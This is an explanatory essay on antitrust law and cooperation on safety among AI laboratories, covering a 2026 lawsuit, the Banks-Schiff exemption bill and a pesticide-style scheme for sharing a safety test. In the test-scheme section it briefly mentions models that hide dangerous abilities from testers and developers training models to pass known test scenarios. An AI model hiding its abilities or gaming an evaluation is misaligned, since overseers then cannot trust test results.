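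If three AI laboratories exchange a training method that makes models more honest, each still decides when to release its next model and what to charge, so customers may get safer products sooner. A court would probably weigh the benefits and allow the exchange. If the three instead agree not to release a new model before March, none can win customers by releasing earlier, and a court could treat the agreement as a restriction of output, a classic offence under the Act. The final version of the American carmakers' smog decree similarly allowed joint research but not agreed delays.

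The two kinds of agreement can be hard to separate. A laboratory that describes its latest safety tests may reveal how close it is to releasing a model. If laboratories agree not to release any model until all of them have installed a new safeguard, they have both shared a method and agreed on a delay.

An agreement among AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended their agreement by saying that racing was dangerous.

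The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection from antitrust claims. Courts must weigh the research's benefits, and companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement are liable for actual damages rather than triple damages. But Felstead points out that the law excludes agreements to restrict output, so it could cover a joint safety laboratory but not a coordinated pause.

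### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies made paid subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow AI development. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

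The plaintiffs' main evidence is that on 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

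The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and endorsing an essay is not a promise to act on it. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match Anthropic's commitment, while Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without making similar commitments. On that evidence, the case against Google and SpaceXAI looks weaker than the case against Anthropic and OpenAI.

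The complaint, as Huamani describes it, concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of safety techniques. But a company lawyer who reads it may still tell safety researchers to stop talking to competitors altogether, because such talks could later look like evidence of a wider deal.

### What the Banks-Schiff bill would permit

Two months earlier, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill that would protect both kinds of cooperation. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers listed risks, such as help with biological weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, theft of a model by certain foreign states, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down.

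Under the bill, companies could exchange information, software, data or staff to deal with these risks without breaking antitrust law. They could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI, but only after sending the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need approval before acting, and the department would have to keep the notice from the public.

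A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. Under the bill's definition of that phrase, only an "insubstantial part" of the activity could serve another purpose. The recipient of a method would also need internal controls to limit the method's use for other purposes.

These conditions would exclude many safety methods. A method that stops a model from helping to build a weapon would probably qualify, but reinforcement learning from human feedback might not, because it makes chatbots more useful as well as safer. Filters against bad medical advice and most fixes for driverless cars would not address the listed risks. The exemption would therefore work best for methods that reduce only extreme dangers, and companies already have the least commercial reason to hide those methods.

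The bill permits sharing without requiring it or setting the price a competitor should pay for a method. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its introduction on 23 July. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also pursued a narrow exemption through the annual defence bill.

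### The dispute over an exemption

Supporters of the bill say that uncertainty about antitrust law is enough to stop useful cooperation, even if a court would eventually allow it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's members were worried about foreign companies copying American models by training on their answers. Meserole said that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about discussing how to detect this copying, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. The article comes from people who helped develop the proposal behind the bill, so it is not a neutral source, but Meserole's account is specific.

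They also argue that a government statement would not be enough, because it would not bind private plaintiffs. The September lawsuit strengthens this argument. Congress faced a similar problem with cybersecurity. The agencies said in 2014 that competitors could share information about threats, but companies remained nervous, and Congress passed an exemption the next year.

Opponents suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both regulations and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Large companies can follow expensive rules more easily, and an agreed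 slowdown would protect the leading companies from competition with each other.

Many antitrust specialists take a middle position. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most respondents opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that reduce competition. The Chamber chose the panel, so the responses may not represent the profession as a whole. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

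The government could improve its guidance quickly. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and Felstead notes that Ferguson voted against withdrawing them. By July 2026 they were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, though a review can take months.

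Both sides could be right, because they are often discussing different agreements. The case for protecting the sharing of safety techniques is fairly strong, since sharing poses less risk to competition than delays do and the main obstacle to it is uncertainty. The case for protecting delays is weaker under the bill as written, because companies could begin a delay as soon as they had sent a secret notice. Requiring the department to publish a summary and set an end date would make abuse harder without preventing an urgent pause.

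It is also hard to tell how much antitrust law keeps companies from sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that its joint safety work did not need one. If companies kept their methods secret even after the government had approved an exchange, their reasons would have to be commercial.

### A pesticide-style scheme for an AI safety test

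An exemption would let companies share but would not pay for research. The pesticide system does both, and it could be adapted for an AI safety test. Suppose a government requires developers to show, before releasing a powerful model, that it does not hide dangerous abilities from testers. Company A spends $12 million on a test for this. It writes the scenarios, builds the scoring software, and checks that the test catches models that researchers have trained to hide their abilities.

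The scheme could work like this:

1. A gives the test to the regulator. For six months nobody else may use it without A's permission, although competitors can satisfy the rule with tests of their own.
2. For the next two years, any developer can use the test after offering to pay A.
3. An independent laboratory runs the test on the developer's model and sends the result to the regulator.
4. If the companies cannot agree on a price within 90 days, an arbitrator sets it. The developer can release its model in the meantime if the model passes.
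5. After the two years, use of the test is free.

The EPA can rely on an old toxicity test for a competitor's product because both products contain the same chemical. AI models differ from one another, so developer A's test results reveal little about developer B's model, which needs its own test. If B received the test scenarios, it could train its model to pass them. An independent laboratory is therefore necessary, because it can test B's model without showing B the scenarios, much as a pesticide company can rely on a competitor's study without reading it.

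If four developers use the test and share its cost equally, each bears $3 million, and A gets $9 million back. But if only one project in three produces a test that works, A spends an average of $36 million for each success and still gets only $9 million back, for a net cost of $27 million. A competitor that waits pays $3 million and takes no risk, so every developer has a reason to wait.

If the arbitrator counts the failed projects, each of the four companies bears $9 million, and A is no worse off than a company that waited. The six months of exclusive use then give A a reason to go first. However, A could pass off unrelated research as failed safety projects, so the regulator should ask companies to register each project when it begins.

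Six months is a guess. A longer period would reward A more but leave competitors using weaker tests for longer, and a ten-year period would outlast any current model. If a danger were urgent, the regulator could skip the exclusive period and pay A a bonus instead.

### Where the scheme fails for unpatented know-how

The scheme would be difficult to apply if A had discovered a way to train honest models and kept it as unpatented know-how. The independent laboratory can test B's model but cannot easily train it for B, so B's engineers would have to learn the method, and A could not make them forget it when a licence ended. The price would have to cover a permanent loss of secrecy, which is much harder to estimate than the cost of a test.

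A could also hand over a complete set of documents but leave out what its engineers know from experience. The regulator could order A to teach B's staff, but if the method failed, an arbitrator would struggle to tell whether A had taught it badly or B had used it badly. Paying part of the fee only when B's model reached an agreed score would give A a reason to teach well, but B might delay the scoring until it had all the help it wanted.

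Collecting payment would also be difficult. A pesticide company has to tell the EPA whose tests it is relying on, but B could use A's idea without telling anyone. Trade-secret law would not help A if B had discovered the method independently, and B might claim it had. Auditors could inspect B's training code, but they might not recognise the method if B had changed it.

The cost of finding the method would be a poor basis for its price, because the engineers probably worked on several projects at once and some of the insight may have come from failures years earlier. A price based on lost customers would again depend on a figure that A could exaggerate.

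The biggest obstacle is that the regulator may not know the method exists. A pesticide company submits its tests because it cannot sell the product without them. Developer A needs to submit only evidence that its model is safe, and may be able to do so without explaining how it trained the model. The government could also require an explanation before allowing release, but A might describe the method vaguely or call it ordinary engineering. To get such methods, the government would probably have to offer enough money for A to come forward, and pay most of it only after other developers had made the method work.
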